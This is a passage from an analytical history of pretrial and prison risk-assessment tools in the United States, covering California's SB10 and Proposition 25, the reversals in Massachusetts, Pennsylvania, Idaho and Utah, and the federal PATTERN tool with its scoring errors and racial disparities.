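At arraignment the judge had to release the person, under the least restrictive conditions that would work, unless the prosecutor asked for detention. In that case, the judge could hold the person for up to three more court days until a full hearing with a lawyer. To order detention until trial, the judge needed clear and convincing evidence that no conditions would protect the public or bring the person back to court. But if the person had a high score for danger and, for example, a serious felony conviction in the past five years, the law presumed that release would be unsafe unless the defense proved otherwise.

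A high score therefore had more force in California than in Kentucky or New Jersey, where a judge could override it at the first decision. In California, it could keep someone detained for a day or two without anyone being able to intervene. The Shared Statement, published 17 days before the rewrite, said that a tool must never recommend detention, but this law went further and let a high score require it.

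Critics sometimes overstated the power Senate Bill 10 gave judges. The JusticeLA coalition, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch, warned that judges could adjust the scoring scales to jail more people. An individual judge could not have done so, because the law gave that power to a statewide panel of four scoring experts and three judicial officers, all chosen by the chief justice. Human Rights Watch also described judges' power to detain as nearly unlimited. The grounds for detention were broad, but the law allowed it only to the extent the state constitution did, and the state supreme court had not yet settled that limit.

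The institute's estimates also complicate the claim that the law would probably have jailed more people. About 3,000 people a year arrested for felonies, 1.3 percent of those booked, would have waited up to 36 hours for a score instead of paying bail and leaving within a few hours. Far more people would have left sooner after a misdemeanor arrest. But these figures cover only the first days after arrest, so they don't show how many people judges would have held until trial, which was the critics' main fear.

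### What courts and probation departments had to do

Every county court had to set up a scoring service, run by its own staff or by a local public agency. An eligible agency had to supervise offenders, advise courts on sentencing and employ peace officers, which in practice meant the probation department. Probation departments would also receive the money for supervising people after release. The law made an exception for Santa Clara County's independent pretrial office but not for San Francisco's, where a nonprofit did the work. SPUR's *Prop 25*, a voter guide from a Bay Area policy group that reluctantly recommended a Yes vote, listed this among the law's main faults.

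The law also gave courts little time to prepare. The Judicial Council had asked for at least two years, but then supported a bill that gave courts 13 months, until October 1, 2019. New Jersey's courts had needed more than two years with a single statewide tool, while California's 58 counties could each choose from an approved list. The law required validated tools that were accurate, reliable and designed to "minimize bias", but it left the Judicial Council to describe the elements of validation afterward. An independent evaluation of the law's effects by race and income was not due until January 2024.

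### The petition forces a choice

In the autumn of 2018, the reformers who had lost in the legislature were still trying to fix the law rather than repeal it. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch told reporters that civil rights groups were drafting corrective bills and trying to influence the rules that courts would write. They were also waiting for the state supreme court to decide a case on judges' power to set bail. He thought most of their concerns would disappear if the court sharply limited preventive detention.

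The bail industry had more at stake: in 2018 it wrote about $6 billion in bonds in California and collected about $560 million in fees, according to the state's Legislative Analyst. On November 20, 2018, its committee, which had raised at least $3 million, submitted 576,745 signatures for a referendum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bail bond industry moves to block sweeping California law* (2018). Raphling said that if the referendum qualified, "that changes everyone's calculus." The petition did qualify, which put the law on hold until voters decided in November 2020.

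In the referendum, voters could either keep the law (Yes) or repeal it (No), but not amend it. Groups that wanted amendments now had to decide whether to defend the law, help the industry repeal it, or stay out. The ACLU's California affiliates eventually took different positions.

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 16, 2018 | All three affiliates | Ended sponsorship; neutral on the bill |
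| August 20, 2018 | All three affiliates | Opposed the bill |
| November 20, 2018 | Northern California | Refused to support the industry's referendum |
| January 2019 | All three affiliates | Condemned the industry when the referendum qualified |
| 2020 | Northern California | Neutral on Proposition 25 |
| 2020 | Southern California | Recommended No |

On the day the bail industry turned in its signatures, the ACLU of Northern California promised never to support "any effort to keep the predatory bail industry in business" and called any suggestion that it stood with the industry "patently false". When the petition qualified, the three ACLU affiliates' directors jointly rejected the "wealth-based, two-tiered system of justice" that the industry wanted to keep. These statements did not commit the affiliates to defending the law, and all three still objected to it.

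In 2020 the ACLU of Northern California still called Senate Bill 10 "deeply flawed", but it warned that repeal could make it much harder to end commercial bail later. This affiliate had made the strongest promise, and it kept that promise by staying neutral. ACLU SoCal (2020) recommended the No vote that the bail industry wanted, but its reasons were that the law would replace bail with biased tools and give more money to police agencies.

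The ACLU's 2018 statement of opposition focused on detention, but the Southern affiliate's voting recommendation two years later objected first to biased tools. The change matches the national turn against risk scores over that period, although the recommendation was only two sentences long and had little room for a full argument.

### Who campaigned, and with what money

Governor Gavin Newsom, the state Democratic Party and SEIU supported a Yes vote. Signers of the official argument for the law included Lenore Anderson, president of Californians for Safety and Justice (one of the original sponsors), and Diana Becton, the district attorney of Contra Costa County. Sam Lewis, director of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, told White that he would have preferred a law with "no assessment tool" but that reformers needed "a base to begin with".

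The No side included several groups with little in common. Bail companies wanted to stay in business. More than two dozen sheriffs argued that bail gave defendants a reason to return to court, although Courthouse News reported in 2018 that some law enforcement groups supported the bill. The president of the state NAACP and the head of the Crime Victims Alliance both signed the official argument against the law.

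On the left, Human Rights Watch and JusticeLA ran a separate campaign. JusticeLA's statement had 23 signers, including De-Bug, the Los Angeles County public defenders' union and Encode Justice, the youth group that later worked on frontier AI bills. Human Rights Watch (2020) endorsed a No vote but also opposed the bail industry's efforts to preserve the old system. It called the law "a backroom deal between legislators, judges, and law enforcement unions".

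The bail industry borrowed freely from the reformers' arguments. By August 2018, bail agents were calling the bill "the Mass Incarceration Act of 2018", according to KPBS, even though the industry also argued that the law would put violent criminals on the streets. Reason's *Bail Bond Industry Attempting to Force California Jail Reforms* predicted that November that the industry would "dredge up every criticism" from the reform camp. The No campaign did so in its summary for the California Secretary of State's voter guide, attacking "computer-generated profiling administered by government bureaucrats" and calling the measure "unfair, unsafe and costly". A crime victims' group writing in CalMatters (2020) compared the tools to software that recommends music and television shows.

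Campaign spending doesn't explain Proposition 25's defeat well. The bail industry gave more than $9 million to the No side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25* (2020). By late October, Steve and Connie Ballmer had given about $6 million to the Yes side, and John Arnold and his political committee had given $5.5 million, together more than the industry's reported total. Industry money mattered most at the petition stage, because without it the law would probably have taken effect in 2019.

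Arnold's support also made it easy for opponents to portray the law as a project of wealthy technologists, because his philanthropy had paid for the PSA. Pete White of the Los Angeles Community Action Network claimed that the tech industry wanted to replace bail companies in profiting from arrested people, but he offered no evidence for this. Arnold Ventures had accepted in 2019 that courts should not base detention on scores, yet in its case for Proposition 25 it praised the law for instructing judges to follow risk-assessment criteria in deciding "whether someone should be detained".

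### Did the algorithm defeat the law?

In the final count, Proposition 25 lost by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, or 56.4 to 43.6 percent, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). Some observers quickly interpreted the result as a rejection of risk scores. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes many uses of algorithms, did so in the headline of *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Symon's *Proposition 25 Fails At Polls* (2020), a report for the California Globe, ran under a line claiming that voters "didn't buy" the risk assessment system. Neither piece cites polling on voters' reasons.

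An October 2019 poll by the Institute of Governmental Studies at UC Berkeley found that 39 percent of likely voters would keep the law, 32 percent would overturn it and 29 percent were undecided. If none of the decided voters switched sides, the undecided voters would have voted No by about five to one. The law thus seems to have failed mainly among people without a settled view, who heard a year of arguments from every side. This is a rough inference from one early poll, and it can't show which argument persuaded them.

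Cost is at least as plausible a reason for the defeat as the algorithm. The official summary, preserved in *Proposition 25* (2020), stated that the new process might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year and save only tens of millions in jail costs. It described the replacement as a "system based on public safety and flight risk" and did not mention an algorithm or a score. Voters had to learn about the algorithm from the campaign arguments, which included warnings about both "a computer's decision" and cost.

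Fear of crime probably swayed some voters too. During the pandemic, courts temporarily set bail at zero for many lesser charges, and Orange County's sheriff, Don Barnes, said that 31 percent of people released there under the order had committed new crimes. He gave no comparable figure for people who had paid bail, so the number can't show that the order increased crime. JusticeLA was also premature in claiming the same policy had shown that less jailing does not increase crime. SPUR warned that the pandemic would make crime data from the period hard to interpret.

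The results are harder to explain as a general demand for harsher justice. The same voters restored voting rights to people on parole with 58.55 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 17, Voting Rights Restoration for Persons on Parole Amendment (2020)*, and rejected Proposition 20, which would have toughened sentencing. Capital & Main (2020) concluded that further reforms may fail "without unified support from progressive voices".

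That reading fits the evidence best. The law lost by more than two million votes, and left-wing opponents of risk scores may have been too few to defeat it themselves. But their opposition meant that liberal voters heard groups they trusted disagree, and it gave the bail industry an argument about discrimination that it could hardly have made credibly alone. The algorithm, the detention powers and the role of probation departments all contributed to the split. The vote can't show whether a law with the same score and the sponsors' original limits would have passed.

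Walters saw the danger about a year before the election, when he compared Senate Bill 10 to a canal project from Brown's first period as governor. Farmers and environmentalists had opposed the canal for opposite reasons. Legislators approved it anyway, and in 1982 voters rejected it by two to one. In California, a law that offends two opposing camps is especially vulnerable, because either camp can pay for a petition to put it on the ballot and both can vote No.

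### What came after the No vote

Reformers had disagreed about what a defeat would lead to. Raphling argued that a Yes vote would leave the state "stuck with it for a generation at least", while a No vote would open the way to strict limits on who could be jailed, with no risk scores. But Lewis told White that he did not expect to live to see cash bail end if it survived this vote.

The first big change came in March 2021, when the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Humphrey* that judges may not keep people in jail solely because they can't afford bail. A judge must consider what the person can pay and whether other conditions would be enough, and may order detention only on clear and convincing evidence that nothing less would work. The ruling gave defendants some of what reformers wanted without requiring risk scores. But it did not abolish money bail, and it left open how the state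 constitution's short list of grounds for detention fits with judges' broader powers.

*Humphrey* is weak support for Raphling's prediction, because the case was already before the court when Californians voted. SPUR had pointed out that the justices might rule against cash bail even if Proposition 25 failed. The legislature is a better test, and Lewis's side looks closer to the truth there. Hertzberg's next attempt, Senate Bill 262 of 2021, would have set bail at zero for most lesser charges without requiring a risk score, but it did not become law. Local courts moved further. In October 2023 the Los Angeles County court stopped using set bail amounts for most nonviolent, less serious charges, after a judge in a lawsuit had blocked the jailing of poor people under the old schedule. Lewis was too pessimistic about change in general, but in the years right after the vote, repeal did not produce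 the statewide law Raphling had hoped for.

Pretrial risk scoring continued after the vote. Voters had rejected a requirement to use it, but counties that already used a tool could keep it. While the law was on hold, the Judicial Council had pressed ahead with pilot programs for risk assessment, and JusticeLA had protested outside the council's San Francisco offices.

The state had by then begun to regulate the tools. Senate Bill 36 came from Hertzberg, Rob Bonta and other supporters of the original law, and the governor signed it on October 8, 2019, according to LegiScan's *CA SB36* (2019). It required that each tool be reviewed for bias at least every three years and that the Judicial Council report publicly to the governor and legislature. Courthouse News described it as a compromise with civil rights critics. The bill restored some of the openness in the sponsors' 2017 version of Senate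 Bill 10, but only after the petition had put that law on hold and the groups that wanted those protections had left the coalition.

Bonta conceded that police had arrested too many people in some communities and that this affected the data. He argued that regular public studies would expose unequal effects so that officials could fix them. His argument addresses the concerns of critics who objected to secrecy or a lack of testing, but much less those of critics who, like Human Rights Watch, rejected any use of a statistical profile. Publishing a racial gap also does not by itself make a court change its cutoffs or stop using the tool.

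## Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Idaho and Utah: mandates stopped, weakened or repealed

California's mandate went to a statewide vote, but in these four states legislators, courts and a sentencing commission made the decisive changes. Massachusetts dropped a mandate before it became law, and Pennsylvania implemented one in a form so reduced that judges ignored it. Idaho opened the tools to inspection. Utah repealed a new bail law, then restored part of it within the year.

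| State | What was at stake | Main objectors | When they objected | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | A required pretrial tool | Harvard and MIT researchers | Before enactment | A commission to study bail |
| Pennsylvania | A required sentencing tool | Civil rights groups, academics, probation officers | After the mandate, before the tool | A much weaker tool |
| Idaho | Pretrial tools with no public access to their data | Legislators citing racial bias | Before a statewide rollout | A transparency law |
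| Utah | A bail law passed after courts had adopted a tool | Sheriffs and prosecutors | After the law took effect | The tool, under revised rules |

### Massachusetts: a letter between two votes

On October 27, 2017, the Massachusetts Senate passed Senate Bill 2185, a broad criminal justice bill. It required the state's pretrial services to create or choose a risk assessment tool for judges if the legislature funded it. One sentence required local testing to "identify and eliminate" unintended bias by race, gender or economic status. Senators also adopted an amendment that made the tool's risk factors, data and bias audits public records, which defense lawyers could demand in court.

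Thirteen days later, eleven researchers at Harvard and MIT asked legislators to slow down. They included Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of research on algorithmic fairness, and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues (2017) accepted in *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* that risk tools "may have a place in the criminal justice system" and might sometimes improve on existing practice. But they wanted the state to study the tools and settle its policy before requiring one, or at least before buying or building one.

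According to the letter, the bill left open which standard of fairness to use, given that no tool could satisfy all of them, and how to treat facts such as housing status that can stand in for race or class. It also left open the definition of "high risk", which the researchers called "a matter of policy, not math". They asked for separate scores for separate risks, since a person likely to miss court because of mental illness needs different help from a person likely to commit a violent crime. They also wanted an independent group to check the tool regularly in each jurisdiction.

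Their most practical warning was that a court system that bought a risk tool too early could get stuck with an unreliable product that was hard to audit, as many local governments had with electronic voting machines. Those governments rushed to buy the machines after the disputed presidential election of 2000. Nearly twenty years later, Barabas and colleagues wrote, many were still tied to a few vendors whose machines were unreliable and whose trade secrets made audits difficult. Officials rarely switched, because they had already spent the money and built their procedures around the machines.

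The criminal justice law that Massachusetts enacted in April 2018 set up a commission to study the bail system, including risk assessment tools, but did not require their use. This is close to what the researchers had asked for, but the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that their letter caused the change. The House and Senate had to reconcile two long bills, and negotiators drop provisions for many reasons.

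The 2017 letter was also much milder than later criticism. The 2019 statement, whose lead author was the letter's first signer, Chelsea Barabas, called the tools' technical problems impossible to resolve. A legislature could have met most of the researchers' conditions in 2017 by taking more time, but that would not have satisfied many of the same critics two years later.

### Pennsylvania: ten years to build a tool judges ignore

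In 2010, well before the national argument over biased scores, Pennsylvania's legislature required the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk tool for use at sentencing, after conviction. The tool was meant to help judges identify people who could safely receive an alternative to the usual sentence.

By the time the commission had a proposal ready, the politics had changed. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023). Critics included the ACLU, the research institute AI Now, well-known academics and local community groups. Many argued that the tool would repeat the racial bias in criminal records. Probation officers objected to the workload. Commission staff told Pruss that the tool had never had public support but that the law required them to adopt one.

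The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts one at a time. It changed the tool to predict new convictions instead of new arrests, because critics argued that arrests partly reflect racial profiling. Judges would no longer see the score, or a chart comparing the defendant with other people. In 2019 Carnegie Mellon researchers audited the tool and found that its separate scale for violent crime gave too many false positives, so the commission dropped that scale. It also raised the cutoff for high risk, but it rejected the auditors' advice to stop using gender.

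The version that courts began using in July 2020 gives a person from 0 to 18 points. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The judge's sentencing form shows the same words, "Additional Information", for totals in the low range (the people least likely to reoffend) and in the high range (those most likely to). For totals in the middle range, it shows "NA".

The tool's output is a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence investigation report, which describes the defendant's background. The tool can change a sentence only if it leads a judge to order a report that the judge would otherwise have skipped, and something in the report then changes the judge's mind. The Carnegie Mellon audit projected that the tool would make counties more consistent in ordering reports, but it assumed that every judge would follow the suggestion.

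Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former commission staff. Only two judges said they regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Judges already had settled habits, with some ordering a report in every trial case, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half thought the reports themselves were unhelpful, since in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.

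Many judges barely knew the tool existed. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who did not believe the county used it, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic disrupted the six months of training the commission had planned, so some of this ignorance may have been temporary, although better training would not have made the reports more useful.

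The sample was small, and only 17 percent of the 86 judges whom Pruss approached took part. Pruss has also campaigned against such technology and hired two consultants from a prisoners' advocacy group to help design the questions. But judges interested in risk assessment were probably more likely to agree to an interview, which would make the tool look more widely used than it was. The commission's own data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

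Pruss concludes that the tool's design and the courts' existing routines mattered more than general suspicion of statistics. Four of the 15 judges were vocal supporters of risk assessment, and some of them preferred a more detailed tool from Ohio that their counties already used. More than half of the 15 wanted different information at sentencing, such as how various sentences affect reoffending.

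She also argues that states should abandon such tools because they cost a great deal and have shown no real benefit. Pennsylvania is better evidence of the cost than of the lack of benefit. Critics had spent years making the tool less powerful, so its failure is little evidence of what the original version would have done. Kentucky's judges, who heard a clear risk level and a recommendation, changed their decisions for a while before returning to old habits.

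Some opponents considered a tool with no effect a success. Hannah Sassaman, the Philadelphia organizer who had demanded "power over" the scores in 2018, said after the vote that the final version would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier ones. The remaining danger was that judges might start to follow it. A report can take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant could keep that person in jail longer than the sentence would have.

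*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings used scores selectively, often to justify punitive conditions they could defend to the public. Pennsylvania's critics therefore had reason to worry about showing judges a score, although hiding it left the tool with little purpose.

### Idaho: from a ban on bias to a right to inspect

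Idaho's debate began with a bipartisan bill in February 2019. The bill would have required pretrial algorithms to be transparent and banned those that showed bias, according to Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019). Its sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican from Caldwell, argued that some programs overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants. The ACLU and NAACP were making the same charge nationally.

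The law that passed that spring kept the transparency rules and dropped the ban. It opens the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool to public inspection and lets defendants review the data and calculations behind their own scores. A company can't use trade secrecy to keep that information from a party in a criminal case.

Dropping the ban made the law easier to apply, because a rule against any bias would have forced Idaho to choose among conflicting definitions of a fair score. A right to inspect the data avoids that choice, but it leaves researchers and defense lawyers to find any racial gap, which they can do only if they have the time and skill to analyze the public records.

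Idaho's rules resemble the amendment that the Massachusetts Senate adopted in 2017. The Massachusetts rules were attached to a mandate and failed with it, but Idaho passed its rules without requiring any court to use a tool. California's Senate Bill 36, passed later in 2019, took a similar approach but added regular bias reviews by public bodies, so it depends less on outside volunteers.

### Utah: a repeal that left the tool in place

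Utah's courts began using a pretrial risk assessment tool statewide before the legislature passed a law about it in 2020, according to Wenzelburger and König (2022) in *The liberal dream of smart detention?*. The law went well beyond risk scores and required judges to release people on the least restrictive conditions that would work. Sheriffs and prosecutors soon complained that judges were releasing dangerous people, and legislators repealed the law in early 2021.

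Wenzelburger and König count the repeal as a defeat for risk scores, but they also report that legislators passed a compromise late in 2021 that changed some of the rules and kept the tool in use. The main dispute was over how readily judges should release people, which had little in common with the civil rights groups' objection that the tools would keep too many people in jail.

Two other states stopped their tools more completely. Alaska wrote a tool into its bail statute and used it in every court from January 2018 (Cravez, 2018, *Pretrial risk assessment tool developed for Alaska*), but repealed the requirement for statewide use in 2019. Iowa was testing the PSA for statewide use when a 2018 budget bill called for an end to the project, and the governor shut it down at the end of that year.

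### Did politics stop the tools, or did their flaws?

Wenzelburger and König, two political scientists at German universities, have studied why states stopped using the tools and why they adopted them. *When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (König and Wenzelburger 2021) compares three states that halted or heavily restricted a pretrial tool. These appear to be Alaska, Idaho and Iowa, because the pair's later article cites the 2021 paper when it discusses those states.

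They conclude that politicization was central and mattered more than the tools' technical properties and performance. Few voters notice a risk tool while it is a project for court administrators. Once governors or leading legislators take it up, people begin to connect it with secrecy, unfairness or dangerous releases. Politicians then find it safer to keep the existing system, whatever the evidence on the tool. In Albright's similar theory of Kentucky judges, officials also avoid the mistakes the public can blame them for.

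All three states restricted or stopped their tools, so comparing them can't show how often a tool survives a political fight. New Jersey's tool survived, even after a lawsuit over a killing allegedly committed by a released man. Politicization is also hard to separate from technical flaws, because opponents often use the flaws to start the political fight, and a complaint about secrecy is partly a complaint about the tool's design.

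Wenzelburger and König's 2022 article covers all 50 states from 2000 to 2020. For each state and year, they recorded whether a statewide tool was in use, which gave 1,050 observations. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an outcome while holding the other factors constant.

States were more likely to have a risk assessment tool if they spent heavily on police and prisons, carried more public debt, or had neighbors that already used one. States with high violent crime were less likely to have one. In one version of the model, a Democratic governor multiplied the odds of having a tool by about 2.3, so a state with a 10 percent chance under a Republican would have had about a 20 percent chance under a Democrat. This effect was clear only when Democrats also controlled the legislature, and it was smaller than the effects of state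 finances and neighboring states.

These results complicate the usual account of pretrial reform as bipartisan. Republicans and Democrats voted together for Kentucky's law, but Wenzelburger and König argue that many Republicans mainly wanted to save money, which would make their support easier to lose once opponents called the tools soft on crime. Alaska, Idaho, Iowa and Utah all had Republican governors when they reversed or restricted these reforms. New Jersey doesn't fit the pattern, because it adopted its tool under a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature. Massachusetts had the same division of power in 2018 but rejected a proposed mandate.

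The study has other limits. It measures whether a state used a tool, not whether a law required one. Leaving out tools with no explicit basis in legislation didn't change the results, but a law can provide for a tool without requiring judges to use it. The study also excludes tools used only in some counties. Lasting differences between states that the data don't capture could explain some of the results. Almost no state had repealed a statewide tool by 2020, so the study offers much more evidence on why states start using scores than on why they stop.

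Of the four states, Utah fits the politicization account best. Legislators acted on a fear of dangerous releases and later kept the tool, which suggests that its accuracy was never the main issue. Idaho fits in part. An elected politician turned bias and secrecy into a legislative issue, but the result was a set of rules for the tools. Idaho also can't serve as an independent test of the account, because it was probably one of the cases used to develop it.

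In Pennsylvania, a fierce political fight changed the tool's contents but didn't stop it, because the statute gave the commission no way to abandon it. Technical evidence also influenced the contents. The commission dropped the violence scale because an audit had found too many errors. Massachusetts fits the theory least well. The researchers publicly objected to the bill's design, but they offered to help legislators improve it. Legislators may still have decided that a study was the safer choice, which would match the theory, but the letter can't show the legislators' reasoning.

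The explanation therefore works better for sudden reversals led by elected officials than for slow changes made by an agency. It also covers critics with different concerns, since those in Pennsylvania feared that a score would lead to harsher punishment, while those in Utah feared that too many people would go free. A more accurate tool might have answered some of Pennsylvania's critics but would have done little to satisfy Utah's, because even a very accurate tool will sometimes recommend releasing a person who then commits a serious crime.

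### Whether early objections made for more durable law

Massachusetts and Idaho, where objections came earliest, have had the least to undo. Massachusetts never imposed its mandate, and Idaho's transparency law is still in force. In Utah, the decisive complaints came after the law took effect, and the state changed its rules twice in 2021. Alaska's requirement lasted less than two years after its tool went live.

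But the early objectors also asked for measures that are easy to keep. A study commission gives nobody a reason to demand its repeal, and a transparency law requires little of officials until someone uses it. The survival of such measures doesn't show that early criticism would have produced a lasting mandate.

California is the clearest evidence that early objections alone don't make a law last. The ACLU and other groups announced their opposition to Senate Bill 10 before the governor signed it, but legislators passed it anyway and voters repealed it. In New Jersey, defenders and prosecutors settled their main disagreements before the bill passed, and the law lasted. Early objections seem to help a law last when lawmakers change the bill enough to give the objectors a reason to defend it. No study appears to have tested this, and a handful of states is too few to establish it.

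Pennsylvania's mandate has lasted since 2010 without accomplishing anything, because the commission met it with a tool that judges could safely ignore. The legislature had required the commission to adopt a tool before anyone knew whether a useful one was possible. It could instead have ordered the commission to develop and test a tool, then held a second vote on whether courts should use it. The commission would then have been free to report that the project wasn't worth finishing.

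The reversals have not spread far. In 2022 Wenzelburger and König thought it unclear whether other states would follow Alaska and Utah. In *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties*, an R Street Institute presentation to Hawaii's legislature, Petis (2026) counted 23 states besides Hawaii whose bail laws involve pretrial risk assessment. That count doesn't separate states that require a tool from those that only allow one.

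## The First Step Act: a prison risk tool built to a legal deadline

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool that didn't yet exist, then waited ten years for it. In December 2018, Congress gave a similar order for federal prisons but allowed only months. The First Step Act required the Justice Department to develop a "risk and needs assessment system" and use it on everyone serving a federal sentence. The tool scores people already convicted, so it has no role in bail, but a low score can help them leave prison earlier.

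The score affects release through time credits. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programs, or 15 days if they were rated minimum or low risk at their last two assessments. Credits let them move earlier to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. People rated medium or high risk can also earn credits, but they must petition the warden to have them applied, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The law bars people convicted of certain offenses, including many violent and sex crimes, from earning credits.

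### The bargain behind the act

The first House bill divided the groups that wanted reform. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy organization, supported it and presented the risk tools as a selling point in *AFP Issues Key Vote Alert in Support of the FIRST STEP Act* (2018). In a letter of May 8, 2018, The Leadership Conference (2018) and 74 other organizations urged the House Judiciary Committee to vote no. They argued that changing how people leave prison would achieve little unless Congress also changed the sentences that put them there.

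On May 21, the coalition repeated its opposition in The Leadership Conference's *Vote “No” on The FIRST STEP Act*, which had 108 cosigners. The ACLU also warned that the bill would use risk assessment in an untested way that could worsen racial and economic disparities. The House passed the bill despite these objections.

In July the Leadership Conference published the Shared Statement against pretrial risk scores. Less than five months later, it endorsed the First Step Act, which required a risk score for every federal prisoner. The main change was in sentencing. The Senate version included four "modest sentencing reforms", according to *Support and Whip YES on the First Step Act, S. 3649*, an appeal for votes by the conservative group FreedomWorks.

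In The Leadership Conference's *Bipartisan Justice System Reform Legislation Makes Modest But Important Changes* (2018), the group's president, Vanita Gupta, gave two examples of what the bill would improve, neither of which depended on a risk score. It would revise mandatory minimum sentences for some drug offenses and correct how the government calculated time off for good behavior.

On December 17, two former opponents, the ACLU and The Leadership Conference (2018), asked senators to vote for the bill and against every amendment. In another letter, they argued that amendments from Senators Cotton and Kennedy would only undermine the bill's bipartisan support. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) listed the national associations of police chiefs and district attorneys among the bill's supporters.

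As in New Jersey, civil rights groups accepted a score as part of a package that included something else they wanted. The tool was probably also easier to accept because the stakes were lower than in bail, where a score can help put a legally innocent person in jail. A bad prison score leaves someone serving the sentence a court has already imposed.

### How PATTERN scores a prisoner

The National Institute of Justice, the Department of Justice's research agency, hired three researchers in April 2019. The department released their tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), on July 19, 210 days after the act became law. The attorney general called it "a good initial step" in the department's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019).

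The schedule left little time to collect new information. The Heritage Foundation's *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program* describes a tool built quickly from an existing prison system. Several of the tool's factors came from a form that the Bureau of Prisons already used to predict serious misconduct inside prison rather than crime after release.

PATTERN has two scales for men and two for women. In each pair, one scale predicts any new arrest (excluding most traffic offenses) or return to federal prison within three years, and the other predicts an arrest for violence. The bureau uses the higher of the two risk levels.

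A hypothetical 35-year-old man is in prison for a nonviolent drug offense. He has a high school diploma and five criminal history points, the federal courts' measure of a person's record. He has an untreated drug problem but no history of violence, escape or prison misconduct, and he hasn't completed any programs. The table uses the current point values.

| Factor | General scale | Violent scale |
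|---|---|---|
| Age 30 to 40 | 21 | 12 |
| Four to six criminal history points | 16 | 6 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| Untreated drug problem | 0 | 0 |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **35** | **16** |

He can lower his general score by 9 points by completing four programs, and by 4 more through residential drug treatment. But age and criminal record count for much more. At 24 he would have started with 49 points, and the longest kind of criminal record adds 40. Among men released in fiscal 2019 whom the tool had scored at least twice, aging accounted for about a third of the average drop in the general score.

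The next table shows how the department converts the men's general score into a risk level. The last column gives results for men released in fiscal 2019, grouped by the current cut points.

| Risk level | Cut points published in December 2021 | Cut points since April 2022 | New arrest or return to prison within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11 or less | 5 or less | 9.6% |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 | 31.4% |
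| Medium | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 | 58.9% |
| High | 45 or more | 55 or more | 77.5% |

With 35 points, the hypothetical man is medium risk under the first set of cut points and low risk under the second. His violence score of 16 is low under both. The attorney general's change to the cut points alone made men with these scores eligible to earn credits at the faster rate.

The cut points were a policy choice from the start. The department had described them as multiples of the average reoffending rate, but the outside reviewers noticed that the multiples changed from one version to the next while the share of prisoners at each level stayed about the same. In the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), they inferred that the multiples had been chosen to produce the desired shares.

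### Errors found after the launch

The department took public comments on the first version and dropped two factors, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, that it thought would widen racial gaps. The Bureau of Prisons began scoring people with the revised tool, version 1.2, in January 2020.

That August the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for the annual review the act requires. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes mistakes they found in the data behind the formula. For example, the developers had counted each day in a prison industry job as a separate completed work program, and had credited people with finishing programs they had only joined.

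Correcting the data changed the weights for 37 of the 60 possible answers. The reviewers then compared the old formula with a provisional corrected one for everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. About 10.9 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women moved to a different risk level. The NPR story *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early* (WUNC, 2022) reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong category.

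Far fewer people, 4.2 percent of men and 4.5 percent of women, moved between the lower two risk levels and the higher two, the change that affects credits. The pandemic had also disrupted prison programs, which limited the immediate effect on credits. Still, a person wrongly placed in the higher two levels could stay in prison longer.

The published scoring sheets also contained typos, including a wrong cut point for men, and the bureau had to reassess 1,745 people. Staff made further mistakes when they filled in the forms by hand. For more than 20 percent of people in custody, a computer check gave a different risk level from the one staff had recorded. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021 but did not start using the corrected weights, in version 1.3, until May 2022, after more than two years of using the faulty ones.

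The faulty data barely affected the AUC, which measures only how well a tool ranks people. For the men's general scale, it was 0.79 before the corrections and 0.78 after.

### Racial gaps in the official reviews

The newest review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019. It reports good AUCs, between 0.745 and 0.776 on the four scales, but also large racial differences in errors. The table gives results for the men's general scale, where "reoffended" means a new arrest or return to federal prison within three years.

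| Men released in fiscal 2019 | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 43% | 50% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 19% | 41% |
| Rated minimum or low, among those who reoffended | 37% | 23% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 72% | 66% |

The second row resembles ProPublica's finding about COMPAS. But COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and PATTERN's general scale is not, because Black men reoffend less often than white men with the same score.

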